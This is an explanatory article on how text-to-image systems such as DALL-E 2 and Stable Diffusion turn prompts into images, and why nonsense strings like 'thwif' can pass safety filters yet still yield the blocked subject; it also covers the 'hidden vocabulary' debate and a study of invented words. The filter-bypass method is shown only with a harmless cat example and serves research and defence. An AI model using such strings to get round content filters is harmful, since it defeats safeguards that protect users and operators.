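# Why text-to-image systems draw pictures from nonsense words that their safety filters let through

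## How a prompt becomes an image and where the safety filters stand

A text-to-image system is a program that takes a written description, called a prompt, and within seconds makes a new picture that fits it. OpenAI opened one such system, DALL-E 2, as a public beta in July 2022. Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and run, followed a month later. Because these systems will draw nearly anything, the companies that offer them add safety filters, programs that block prompts or pictures that break the companies' rules.

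A safety filter and a generator (the part of the system that makes the image) usually respond to the same words in compatible ways. But the filter lets some nonsense words, strings with no meaning for human readers, through, and the generator still produces a definite picture from them, sometimes of something the filter is meant to block. Following one harmless prompt, "a cat on a sofa", through the system helps show how this can happen.

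### From letters to an embedding

Neural networks compute on numbers, so the first program in the chain splits the prompt into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* argues against using one token per word on the grounds that the same word can have different meanings, as "match" does. A vocabulary of whole words would also have no entry for a word its makers had never seen.

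DALL-E 2 and the early versions of Stable Diffusion both rely on CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and used byte-pair encoding to split its text into tokens. This method starts from single characters, finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large body of text, adds their combination to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary is full, which for CLIP meant 49,152 entries. Common words become single tokens, and uncommon ones are split into several shorter pieces called subwords. The software can therefore split anything a user types into tokens. It turns "a cat on a sofa" into five tokens and adds a marker at each end, which makes seven.

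Next, the text encoder turns the tokens into vectors, which are lists of numbers. It looks up a vector for each token (512 numbers in CLIP's base version), adds a second vector that depends on the token's position, and passes all seven vectors through twelve layers. Each layer updates every position using a weighted mixture of its own vector and the ones before it, with weights computed from the vectors themselves. Radford and colleagues masked later positions, so the vector at "cat" carries information from "a" and "cat" but not from "sofa". The end marker comes last, so its vector draws on the whole prompt. CLIP applies one more linear step to the end marker's vector from the top layer and uses the result as the prompt's embedding, which represents the text as a point or direction in space.

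### Closeness as an angle

An embedding means something only because of how the encoders learned to place it. Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet and gave them to the two encoders in batches of 32,768 pairs. Each batch allows 32,768 true pairings of picture and text and more than a billion false ones. Training pulls the embeddings of the true pairs together and pushes those of the false pairs apart. The measure of closeness throughout is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

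cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths makes the result depend only on their directions.

Suppose embeddings had just two numbers, and an encoder placed "cat" at (4, 3), "kitten" at (3, 4) and "car" at (−3, 4). All three vectors have length 5, so the cosine of the angle between any two is their dot product divided by 25. For "cat" and "kitten" the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, which gives a cosine of 0.96 and an angle of about 16 degrees. For "cat" and "car" it is −12 + 12 = 0, which gives a right angle, so the two words are unrelated by this measure. A vector at (8, 6) is twice as long as "cat" but would have a cosine of exactly 1 with it, because both point in the same direction. Real embeddings work the same way with hundreds of numbers.

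During training, CLIP converts these cosines into probabilities. For caption i, the probability of picture j is exp(s_ij/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over every picture in the batch, where s_ij is the cosine between the caption and the picture and τ is a number called the temperature. Training raises the probability of the true picture for each caption and, by the same calculation in reverse, the probability of the true caption for each picture. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07, at which a picture whose cosine is 0.1 higher than another's gets about four times the probability. They let τ fall as low as 0.01 during training, where the same gap multiplies the probability about 22,000 times. Small differences in cosine can therefore decide which picture CLIP matches to a caption, which makes it awkward to judge a string by one fixed cut-off on the raw cosine.

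This procedure does not check whether a caption contains real words. Every sequence of tokens receives an embedding, and every embedding has some cosine similarity to the embedding of "cat".

### From noise to a cat on a sofa

DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and many later systems make pictures by diffusion, a method that removes noise step by step. To train the generator, developers take a picture with its caption and spoil the picture with random noise:

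x_t = √a · x_0 + √(1 − a) · ε

Here x_0 is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and a runs from nearly 1 (almost clean) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). The network receives the noisy picture x_t, the noise level and the embedding of the caption, and estimates ε. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise.

A guess about the noise is also a guess about the picture. Suppose a = 0.64, so that the two square roots are 0.8 and 0.6. A pixel of value 0.5 with noise of 1 becomes 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. If the network estimates the noise correctly, solving the equation for the original pixel gives (1.0 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5, the correct value. If it estimates 0.5 instead, the result is (1.0 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.875, a brighter pixel.

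To generate an image, the system runs the same network on a canvas of random noise. The network estimates the noise as though there were a real picture beneath it. The system subtracts part of that estimate and repeats the process, typically for a few dozen steps. Early steps set the layout, perhaps a dark shape on a wide pale one, and later steps add details such as fur and upholstery.

The prompt steers the image toward a cat on a sofa through conditioning, in which the network receives the text embedding at every step and adjusts its estimate accordingly. In Stable Diffusion, each region of the unfinished picture receives a weighted mixture of the encoder's vectors for the separate tokens, so the region that becomes the animal can draw mostly on "cat" while another draws mostly on "sofa". DALL-E 2 adds a network before the image generator that predicts the CLIP embedding of a matching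 image from the prompt and its CLIP text embedding, and the generator works mainly from that prediction. Both systems also use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect at each step.

The generator receives the text only as vectors. If the vectors for an odd string resemble those for "cat", it will draw something like a cat.

### The two places where a filter can stand

A company can use a prompt filter, which checks the text before generation, or an image filter, which checks the finished picture and withholds it if necessary. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page, the system makes no image when its filters identify a text prompt that may break the company's policies. If the prompt is "a cat on a sofa", both the text and the picture pass, and the user sees the picture.

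OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which covers the next version, describes several separate safeguards. ChatGPT, through which users reach the generator, may refuse to write a prompt. Classifiers, including OpenAI's existing moderation service, check the conversation for violations, and blocklists forbid specific words or phrases in a variety of categories. ChatGPT also rewrites the user's text, for example by removing the names of public figures, and only the rewritten prompt goes to the generator. Image classifiers may then block the generated image.

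These programs are separate from the generator, and none has direct access to what the text encoder computed from the prompt. The blocklist contains only strings. The classifier for suggestive images uses the image half of CLIP with its weights frozen, but its safety score comes from a small model on top, which OpenAI trained on its own examples. The classifier and the generator can therefore treat the same concept differently, even though both build on CLIP.

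To train that image classifier, OpenAI's engineers first used a text moderation service to sort prompts into safe and unsafe, and gave each picture the label of its prompt. These labels were unreliable because prompts flagged as unsafe could still yield safe images. The engineers then cleaned the labels with a service that scored the pictures themselves. On images from an early user trial, the share of suggestive pictures that the classifier caught rose from 83.0% to 89.8%. On another test set, the share of harmless images that it wrongly flagged fell from 16.9% to 9.6%. These results show that judging a prompt is an imperfect way to judge its picture, even when the prompt is in ordinary English, though they do not measure how often a prompt filter errs.

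In the same document, OpenAI reports a related weakness to what it calls "visual synonyms," harmless words that describe how a forbidden thing looks without naming it. OpenAI concludes that these expose a weakness in input checks and that a system needs several layers of safeguards. A careful human reader would often catch a visual synonym because its words keep their ordinary meanings, but no reader could catch a word that has no meaning.

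### The word that drew a cat

In 2023, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Duke University reported that strings meaningless to people could pass the filters of image systems and still produce pictures of specific things. In a harmless demonstration, they set up a filter that blocked cats and dogs. The string "thwif" passed it, and DALL-E 2 drew a cat.

A plain blocklist would let "thwif" through because the word is not on it. But filters often also flag terms with strong associations to forbidden ones, according to *AI Art Generators Can Be Manipulated to Generate Inappropriate Content*, a news summary of the research. A filter of that sort should stop "kitten" along with "cat", which leaves the question of why it lets through a string that the generator turns into a cat.

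The magazine IEEE Spectrum reported the researchers' explanation in November 2023. A Best of AI digest with the same headline as the magazine's article, *AI Art Generators Can Be Fooled Into Making NSFW Images* (2023) (NSFW means "not safe for work"), says the filters "do not recognize these nonsense words as linked to forbidden terms". The researchers were much less sure why the generator draws pictures from these words. Yinzhi Cao, a Johns Hopkins security researcher and the study's senior author, suggested that the training data included languages other than English, and that syllables resembling "thwif" might be related to "cat" in one of them.

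Cao's suggestion could be right for a system that relies on CLIP, but it remains a guess until somebody identifies the syllables and the language. Radford and colleagues chose CLIP's training pairs with a list of 500,000 search queries, and the core of the list was words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. That tilts the data towards English but does not keep other languages out, because a caption needed only to contain one of the queries, and names, loanwords and shared spellings occur in captions of every language.

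The researchers also pointed to context, which seemed to largely explain why DALL-E 2 could treat ordinary English words as if they were other ordinary words. Daily Bite's *Fooling AI To Create NSFW Images*, a newsletter item on the same findings, gives a prompt in which "maintenance" has a wet nose and an owner who pets it, and DALL-E 2 drew a dog. Cao said of another such word, "If 'glucose' is used in other contexts, it might not mean 'cat.'" The accounts disagree about whether context also explains the nonsense words. Daily Bite applies the guess to them too, while the longer news summary offers it only for ordinary words and gives Cao's remark about other languages for the nonsense words. The evidence for context is therefore stronger for ordinary words like "maintenance" than for nonsense words like "thwif".

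The explanation contains two claims, and they can fail separately.

According to the similarity claim, "thwif" gets through because the filter scores it as too weakly linked to the forbidden term "cat" to block, while the generator's text encoder places it near enough to "cat" for a cat to appear. The two programs could treat the same string differently for at least two reasons. The filter and the generator may use different encoders, which place the string at different distances from "cat". Or they may use similar encoders, but the filter's threshold, the score above which it blocks, may require a much closer match than the generator needs to draw a cat. The first problem would call for a filter that encodes text as the generator does, and the second for a lower threshold, which would produce more false positives.

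According to the context claim, "thwif" may contribute very little, and the system draws the animal because of surrounding words such as "purring" or "whiskers". A filter that checks for forbidden terms one at a time would find none, because the forbidden idea comes from a combination of harmless words.

Both explanations can apply to a single prompt, with the string making a cat slightly more likely and the rest of the sentence making it much more likely. Varying the string and the sentence independently would separate the two effects. Similarity would be the better explanation if "thwif" alone kept producing cats, or if "a thwif with four doors and a number plate" produced a cat. If the second prompt produced a car, the sentence would be the better explanation.

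## What counts as a nonsense word for the model

"Thwif" begins like "thwart" and "thwack", and an English speaker can pronounce it easily. Linguists call such a string a pseudoword because the sounds of the language allow it but it has no meaning yet. Pseudowords can become words. *Signal in Noise* (2022), a study of how much information random letter sequences carry for a language model, gives the example of "cyberspace", which was a pseudoword before the internet. The boundary between pseudowords and impossible jumbles is also gradual when people judge how word-like a string is.

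Whether a string is nonsense therefore depends on who reads it, and when. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) reports tests of invented words on Stable Diffusion 1.5. One of them, "skogum", had passed a check against an English dictionary, but the model drew forests for it, and "skog" is Swedish for forest. Two strings that Fraser's program had put together at random also turned out to be real. "Gopis" are the milkmaids who adore Krishna in Hindu tradition, and "coxen" is part of the name of Coxen's fig parrot, an endangered Australian bird.

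Researchers can also mistake a real word for a nonword. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) try to generate the picture that a person would imagine on meeting a word that does not exist. Their example is "calve", which might bring to mind both "calf" and "cave", but "calve" is a real verb used of both cows and glaciers. The mistake does not undermine their larger point. Psycholinguists have found that people read fairly predictable meanings into nonwords, and Matsuhira and colleagues assume that these meanings come from words that sound similar.

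A text encoder has no dictionary and does not process sound. How it represents a strange string depends first on how a program called the tokeniser splits the string into tokens.

### How byte-pair encoding cuts up a string

Byte-pair encoding began as a way to compress files. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it for translation programs, whose vocabularies typically held only 30,000 to 50,000 words. Many rarer words are made of familiar parts. Among 100 rare words in their German training text, Sennrich and colleagues counted 56 compounds and 21 names, which a program can often translate piece by piece or copy.

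Their toy example learns from four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". Each word starts as separate letters followed by a dot that marks the end of the word, and each merge joins the most common pair of neighbouring symbols.

| Merge | low | lowest | newer | wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | l o w · | l o w e s t · | n e w e r · | w i d e r · |
| r with · | l o w · | l o w e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
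| l with o | lo w · | lo w e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
| lo with w | low · | low e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
| e with r· | low · | low e s t · | n e w er· | w i d er· |

If each word occurs once, five pairs tie for most common at the start, with two occurrences each, so the first merge is an arbitrary choice among them. After four merges, the vocabulary contains ten letters, the dot and four longer pieces: "r·", "lo", "low" and "er·".

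To cut up a new word, real or invented, the program spells it out in letters and repeats the merges in the order it learned them. "Lower" is not one of the four words, but it comes out as "low" and "er·", which is also how an English speaker would divide it. The invented "lowider" comes out as "low", "i", "d" and "er·". "Tsiow" contains none of the merged pairs, so it stays as five letters and a dot.

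The toy version would still fail on "cat", because neither "c" nor "a" occurs in its four training words. Sennrich and colleagues also mention that if every "safeguar" in the training text has been merged into "safeguard", the shorter piece may have no entry of its own. They never saw this happen in their tests.

CLIP's tokeniser closes both gaps. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmseg.utils.tokenizer*, a copy of OpenAI's own code, starts from bytes instead of letters. Computers store every character, in any alphabet, as one or more bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The vocabulary contains all 256 bytes, once in plain form and once with an end-of-word mark, so no character can be unknown. It also keeps an entry for each of its 48,894 merges, including the intermediate ones. With the two markers that open and close a prompt, this makes 49,408 entries. Radford and colleagues gave 49,152,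 and the difference of 256 would arise if they counted each byte once.

The code also converts everything to lower case, so "Thwif" and "THWIF" are the same string to CLIP. It then applies the merges, earliest first, until none fits. The word "thwif" becomes at most five tokens, one for each letter, all of them in the vocabulary. The same letters always give the same tokens.

CLIP's tokeniser can surprise people who expect it to mark unfamiliar words as unknown. A user on the forum of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wanted to pick out the non-English sentences in a collection by counting the tokens marked as unknown. In a post titled *Urgent! Weird behavior of CLIPTokenizer when encoding out of vocabulary /non-English text*, the user complained that the tokeniser cut the foreign text into known pieces, just as it did with English.

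Some known tokens are poorly learned, though. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (2024) refers to earlier work on "glitch tokens", vocabulary entries that got too little training and cause odd output from language models. CLIP could have such tokens too. If few training captions contained a token, its vector would have stayed close to its random starting values, and the encoder would still use it.

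### Misspellings, inventions, jumbles and misplaced words

People call several different things nonsense, and they reach the encoder in different states.

Human readers usually recover the real word behind a misspelling without noticing. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) tested how well CLIP handles misspellings and other changes in wording. They had seven CLIP models rank about a million video frames by closeness to each of 190 search queries, then altered the queries and ranked the frames again. Typing errors and swapped letters left the top of the ranking mostly in place. Synonyms and paraphrases disturbed it far more, although a paraphrase keeps the meaning and contains no mistakes. Typos still changed the rankings slightly, and even a full stop at the end of a query changed some of them. These are search results, and a shift that reorders a ranking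 may not change what a generator draws.

Some typos produce another real word. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Chanakya and colleagues that changing one character can turn one word into another and make the image system draw a different object. Someone who types "a goat on a lake" instead of "a boat on a lake" should expect a picture of a goat. The tokens for "goat" contain no information about the intended word, although "lake" may suggest it.

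Other invented words have familiar parts. Fraser built 200 of these from sound clusters that English tends to use for related things, such as "sn-" (snout, sniff, sneeze) and "cr-" (crash, crush, crumble), and from endings such as "-oid" and "-ling". Stable Diffusion drew humanoid robots for "snudgeoid", dune buggies for "crashax" and a character in the style of the Asterix comics for "broomix". These were the only three invented words that Fraser accepted as giving fully consistent pictures with no real word behind them.

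Fraser attributes the pictures to the sounds of the words, and "snudgeoid" is fair evidence for that. "Crashax" and "broomix" are weaker evidence because they contain the English words "crash" and "broom". Fraser excluded "crashor" and "groomus" because "crash" and "groom" are complete English words, and the same rule would leave only "snudgeoid". Sound can also reach the encoder only through spelling, and only if the tokeniser happens to split the word in a helpful place. Fraser calls such a split likely for "snudgeoid", but this is a guess that anyone could check by looking up the tokens.

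Jumbles have no parts that a person would recognise. AI Weirdness' *Reading tea leaves*, a blog post about DALL-E 2, reports that "wltlttf", a leftover from an early neural network that made up names for paint colours, produced a crisp set of identifiable pictures. So crisp pictures are not evidence that a string has a meaning. Most of Fraser's unpronounceable strings produced unrelated images, but "wtxmtb" produced the same kind of picture every time, which Fraser attributed to a chance combination of tokens.

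The fourth kind is a real word that the model matches to an unrelated picture, such as "glucose" read as a cat. The word is in every English dictionary and presumably appears in many of CLIP's training captions. Only its match with the picture is odd, and Cao noted that this match may not hold in other contexts. A spelling check would catch the first three kinds at least some of the time, but it would never catch this one.

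### The dispute over a hidden vocabulary

At the end of May 2022, a claim spread on Twitter that DALL-E 2 had a secret language. It came from Giannis Daras, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (Daras and Dimakis, 2022) starts from the known defect that the lettering DALL-E 2 puts in its pictures is usually gibberish. Daras and Dimakis copied some of this lettering and used it as a prompt. "Vicootes", taken from a picture of two farmers discussing vegetables, produced vegetables. "Apoploe vesrreaitais", from the same scene, produced birds fairly reliably and in several styles.

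A longer phrase, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", produced bugs in about half of the images and other things, mostly animals, in the rest. When Daras and Dimakis put the word "eating" between the bird phrase and the bug phrase, some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs.

In "Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2", Daras and Dimakis report that robust examples of gibberish with a consistent meaning were hard to find and took a lot of experimentation, and that some gibberish produced unrelated images. They looked for words in other languages that the strings might be misspelling and found none. They conjectured that the strings are adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder, meaning inputs that a network treats quite differently from how a person would. If so, the vector for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" lies close to the vector for "bird". They could not check this because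 outsiders could only send prompts to DALL-E 2 and look at the results.

The first reply to Daras and Dimakis was that they had been lucky and selective. The Conversation warned that people who share AI images have usually picked them from a larger set. Suppose one gibberish word in ten happened to give pictures that fit its original caption. Someone who tried 20 such words would have an 88% chance of finding at least one that did (1 − 0.9²⁰). Daras and Dimakis did not count how many strings they had tried and dropped.

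Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, went through the examples on Twitter. Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand* reports that the bug phrase gave undersea creatures and rocks when Hilton added "3D render". Hilton also repeated an example in which two whales talk about food. In the original, the whales' subtitles read "Wa ch zod rea", which gave pictures of seafood when used as a prompt. In *Text To Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims*, Felton (2022) reports that Hilton's whales said "Evve waeles", which Hilton took for either nonsense or a corruption of "whales". HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language* quotes Hilton's conclusion that DALL-E has no secret language, "or at least, we haven't found one yet". But Hilton also found that the bird phrase gave birds every time and conceded that there was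 "for sure something to this".

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, distinguished the lettering DALL-E 2 draws from the strings that work as prompts. According to Bach (2022), the model draws different lettering each time it is given the same caption, so the lettering is not a word for anything. A random string can still land in a consistent region of the embedding space and give consistent pictures. The bird phrase could therefore be a reliable prompt for birds even if it appeared in a picture of farmers by accident. Chance and selection are good explanations for its appearance in that picture, but they don't explain why it would reliably produce birds.

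In the tea-leaves experiments, the lettering in a DALL-E 2 picture of tea leaves included "Te at Ecnge", and prompting with that string produced cups of tea, tea plantations and one stork. Lettering from pictures of marshmallow breakfast cereal produced food, though seldom marshmallows. A chart of common mammals labelled a snail "cnlomeno", and that string produced bits of food and grand architecture. The blogger guessed that the lettering is not fully random, because it often contains scrambled pieces of the caption, as "Te at" does. If so, some "secret words" are DALL-E 2's own misspellings, and they work about as well as other typos.

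### Swifts, weavers and Latin names

"Apoploe vesrreaitais" may produce birds because CLIP's tokeniser splits it into fragments of bird family names. In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Millière (2022) points out that the phrase shares opening tokens with Apodidae, the swift family, and Ploceidae, the weaver family. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* gives one plausible split of "apoploe" as "apo", "plo" and "e". Millière suggests that these shared tokens may explain the birds, though perhaps only in part. The phrase is not a misspelling of "bird" or of anything in the farmers' caption.

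"Apostle" and "apocalypse" also begin with "apo", which counts against Millière's account, but byte-pair encoding weakens this objection. Common words tend to have their own tokens, so a short piece like "apo" appears mainly in rarer words, and many of the rare words in photo captions are names of species and families. That would favour Millière's account, but someone would have to count the captions to check. The account also doesn't explain what "vesrreaitais", the longer half of the phrase, contributes.

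The Conversation raised a difficulty that none of these explanations resolves. Removing single characters from the gibberish words appears to spoil the images in very specific ways. If the strings matched their pictures by pure luck, there would be no reason to expect any pattern in the damage. Tokenisation does explain why removing one letter may change the picture so much. In the toy vocabulary above, "lower" splits into "low" and "er·", but without its first letter it splits into "o", "w" and "er·", losing the most meaningful piece. However, tokenisation doesn't predict what the picture will change into, and neither does a list of shared opening tokens.

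Millière's other experiments suggest that the overall look of a string matters, as well as its pieces. Made-up names in the style of biological Latin produced pictures of organisms in more than one image system. Made-up place names produced pictures of the kind of place each name suggested. DALL-E 2 drew a German or Austrian village for "Woldenbüchel", an old Italian town for "Valtorigiano" and a historic French town for "Beaussoncour". DALL-E mini, a smaller system with a different tokeniser and different training data, drew something like seventeenth-century French portraits for "Beaussoncour" instead of a town.

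These strings need not contain a meaningful part of any existing word. Millière's explanation is that certain letter combinations are common in the names of a given kind of thing, and the network has learned to connect those combinations with pictures of that kind. Similarly, a person who has never heard of Valtorigiano would guess that it has something to do with Italy. Millière describes the associations as mostly vague. The paper shows a few samples for each name, which is enough to establish that the effect occurs but not how often.

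Hilton had made much the same guess about the bird phrase, saying that it looked like a two-part species name. The guess also fits the bug phrase, though no one seems to have noticed how well. Half of that phrase's images showed bugs, most of the others showed animals, and the "3D render" version still had creatures in it. The phrase therefore produces animals more consistently than bugs, which is roughly what Latin-looking nonsense should do. For the bird phrase, the Latin look could explain why the images show an animal, and the shared tokens could explain why that animal is a bird. Each step in this explanation is plausible, but it was pieced together after the fact.

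### What it can mean to say that the word means "bird"

An image system draws a picture for every string, including "wltlttf", so in one sense every string has a meaning. Daras and Dimakis must have had a different sense in mind.

It is more useful to say that a string means "bird" to DALL-E 2 if it keeps producing birds when the user generates another image, changes the style, or puts the string into a new sentence. Anyone with access to the system can test this, and a string can pass to varying degrees. The bird phrase did well, but the bug phrase did badly. It produced bugs only half the time and stopped producing them when Hilton added two words about style.

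Even the bird phrase does not match the English word exactly. Some of its images show flying insects, and Daras and Dimakis also gloss it as "something that flies". The phrase does produce related pictures, but no English word has to cover exactly that group.

To call the nonsense words a language is also to claim that they combine and that speakers reuse them to refer to the same things. Combining the words for birds and bugs worked in some images, but according to The Conversation, gibberish words do not reliably combine. DALL-E 2 did not reliably write the same gibberish twice for one caption. Shoemaker groups the episode with similar claims, including one from 2017, when newspapers printed garbled exchanges between Facebook's negotiating programs as samples of a machine language.

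Consistent pictures also do not show what makes them consistent. A vector near "bird", shared tokens and a Latin look would each explain why DALL-E 2 draws birds, so more birds from DALL-E 2 cannot show which explanation is right. Pictures from a different system might help decide. Daras and Dimakis wondered whether Google's Imagen, which processes prompts with a language model instead of CLIP, would have a hidden vocabulary too. If the birds depend on the pieces "apo" and "plo", a system that splits the phrase elsewhere should not draw them, but if they depend on the Latin look, it should still draw some kind of animal.

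## How consistently invented words produce the same picture

The argument over the bird phrase rested on a handful of strings that people noticed because they worked. In a fairer test, researchers choose the strings first, generate the same number of pictures for each, and count how often the pictures agree, including for strings that fail. Fraser ran such a test as the second of two studies in the 2026 paper, and it produced the robot pictures for "snudgeoid" and the dune buggy pictures for "crashax".

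Fraser started from "crungus", a made-up word that became known online in 2022 because image systems kept drawing the same sort of creature for it. Fraser suspected that the spelling was the cause, although the usual explanation was an accident of the tokeniser or the embedding space. "Crungus" starts like "crash" and "crumble", shares "ung" with "fungus" and "dungeon", and ends like a Latin name. If those resemblances produce the creature, other words built from similar pieces should give more consistent pictures than words built at random.

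### 354 strings, 16 pictures each

A program joined ten openings (such as "cr-" and "sn-"), ten middles (such as "-udge-" and "-ash-") and eight endings (such as "-oid" and "-ax"). It produced 200 words of five to nine letters that were not in an English dictionary. Linguists call sound clusters like these phonesthemes. Another is "gl-", as in "glow", "gleam" and "glitter".

For comparison, Fraser added 100 random pronounceable strings, such as "diwoz", and 50 strings of consonants, such as "nkblq". Fraser also included four words whose pictures were already known: "crungus", "goblin", "fungus" and "mushroom". Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew each string 16 times, using "a" followed by the string as the prompt, for a total of 5,664 pictures.

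Fraser turned every picture into an embedding with the image half of CLIP and found its nearest neighbour, the picture with the highest cosine similarity among the other 5,663. A string's score, called Purity@1, is the share of its 16 pictures whose nearest neighbour came from the same string. For example, if a dune buggy drawn for "crashax" is most similar to another "crashax" picture, it counts as a hit. If it is most similar to a tractor drawn for another word, it counts as a miss. Twelve hits out of 16 give a score of 0.75.

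| Group | Strings | Mean score | Median score | Perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words built from sound clusters | 200 | 0.371 | 0.313 | 7 |
| Random pronounceable strings | 100 | 0.209 | 0.063 | 2 |
| Consonant strings | 50 | 0.141 | 0 | 1 |
| Words with known pictures | 4 | 0.672 | 0.688 | 1 |

For a typical sound-cluster word, then, about five or six pictures in 16 had their closest match within the same set.

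If neighbours were random, the expected score would be about 0.3%, because each picture has 15 siblings among 5,663 candidates. Even the consonant strings averaged about fifty times that, but scores varied widely between strings. More than half of the consonant strings scored zero, and half of the random pronounceable strings had at most one hit in 16. A minority of meaningless strings have a strong and consistent effect on the picture, and the rest have little effect that this score can detect.

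### The same seeds for every word

A seed is the number that fixes the random noise from which a picture starts. Fraser used seeds 1000 to 1015 for every string, so the fourth picture for "diwoz" and the fourth picture for "nkblq" started from the same noise. Since the early steps set the layout, two strings that steer the generator only weakly may produce much the same picture at the same seed. A match between those two pictures counts as a miss. Only a match with one of the other 15 pictures for the same string counts as a hit, and those all started from different noise.

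Using the same seeds for every string lowers the scores. If a string had no effect at all, its pictures would nearly match the same-seed pictures of every other ineffective string, and its score would be close to zero, below the 0.3% that random neighbours would give. This makes it safer to say that the scores are above chance, but it makes the gap between the groups harder to interpret, because it mostly lowers the scores of weak strings, which are probably more common among the random ones. Fraser could check this without generating new pictures by leaving same-seed pictures out of the search for neighbours.

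Evidence from another system suggests the effect is real. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) gave the image service Midjourney 130 prompts that it was unlikely to know, including fantasy names, Finnish words and garbled words such as "tractoajrte", all with the same seed. Unrelated prompts produced close variants of the same few pictures, one of them a woman with a bird in place of a hat. When they changed the seed, the same prompt produced a different picture that kept only some of the motifs.

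Fraser takes a Purity@1 score of zero to mean that a string's pictures scatter at random. If Stable Diffusion behaves at all like Midjourney here, a string can also score zero because it produces the same pictures as many other strings. Purity@1 alone is not enough to distinguish these two failures.

### What a perfect score leaves open

The score depends only on each picture's nearest neighbour, so a word could score 1.0 without producing 16 similar pictures. For example, eight cats and eight cars could score 1.0 if each cat's closest match was another cat and each car's closest match was another car. Fraser describes the pictures for the three winning words as consistent across all 16 seeds, which is better evidence than the score alone. Nobody else rated them, and Fraser says human judges would strengthen the result.

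The score also depends on what else is in the pool. "Mushroom" scored 1.0, but the other three known words averaged nine hits in 16, although "goblin" and "fungus" are ordinary English words. One likely reason is that some pictures for "fungus" look most like pictures for "mushroom". So a word with a clear meaning can still score badly if another word on the list has a similar meaning.

Fraser compared the pictures using the image half of CLIP ViT-L/14, the same model whose text half provides Stable Diffusion 1.5's text embeddings. The two halves were trained together to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. The generator may therefore emphasise the features that CLIP detects best, and two pictures that CLIP rates as similar may look less alike to a person. Repeating the comparison with an image encoder trained without captions would show how much this matters.

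### Whether the sounds are responsible

Seven sound-cluster words scored 1.0. Fraser excluded four of them. "Skogum", "crashor" and "groomus" contain real words, and "drudgea" produced pictures of news media, presumably because of the Drudge Report, a news website. Fraser regards the other three, "snudgeoid", "crashax" and "broomix", as new visual concepts built from sound alone, although "crashax" and "broomix" begin with the real words "crash" and "broom".

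Three words out of 200 could also be chance. When the consonant string "wtxmtb" scored 1.0, Fraser noted that a 2% rate of spurious hits predicts one among 50 strings. The same rate predicts four among 200. Combining both control groups gives a lower rate, because only one of their 150 strings got a perfect score that no real word explained. That rate predicts one or two among 200, and three would still not be surprising.

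The averages support Fraser's view better than the winners do. The gap between 0.371 and 0.209 would arise by chance about once in 100,000 times if the two kinds of string behaved alike. However, the two kinds may differ in more than their sounds.

Fraser searched for hidden real words only among the perfect scorers, so the average of 0.371 still includes every other word that contains one. There must be plenty of these, because more than 20 of the 100 ways to join one of the openings to one of the middles make a whole English word, such as "skunk", "sloth", "sludge", "broth" or "gloom". If a fifth of the 200 words contained a real word, these scored as well as the four known ones, and the rest did no better than random strings, the average would be about 0.30. That would account for more than half of the gap without any effect from sound. The figures behind this estimate are crude, especially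 the one from the four known words, but Fraser could replace them by dropping words that contain real ones and recalculating.

The two groups also differ in length, although Fraser calls the sound clusters the only systematic difference between them. The random strings have three to five letters, while every sound-cluster word has at least five. Longer strings usually have more tokens, which may give the generator something more distinctive to work with.

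The results for individual openings and endings don't fit the theory especially well either. Fraser singles out "-ix" as arguably the strongest cluster because it comes from Asterix and similar comic-book names, but words ending in "-ix" had the lowest average of the eight endings, 0.295. Among the openings, "cr-" did best with 0.473 and "gl-", a textbook phonestheme, did worst with 0.273. Fraser attributes the "gl-" result to words like "glow" and "gleam" not suggesting any particular object. That is reasonable, but it narrows the claim to clusters that bring objects to mind.

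"Snudgeoid" is the only winner that does not begin with a common English word. It contains "nudge", which has no obvious link with robots, but its ending may be enough to explain the robots in its pictures. "Android" and "humanoid" also end in "-oid", a suffix meaning "resembling", so this would be ordinary word-building rather than sound symbolism. Fraser's list of openings associates "sn-" with noses, sneaking and quick movement, none of which suggests a robot. Fraser adds a mechanical connotation, based on "snick" and "snap", only when explaining the pictures. A proper test of the theory would require writing down the expected picture before the system draws it.

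The scores for "crashor" and "crashax" count against the simplest rival explanation, that the embedded English word determines the whole picture. Both words were in the same pool and both scored 1.0. If "crash" alone had determined the pictures, some pictures for one word should have had their nearest neighbour among the pictures for the other. So the endings made a difference, whether through their sound, their meaning or the tokens they produce.

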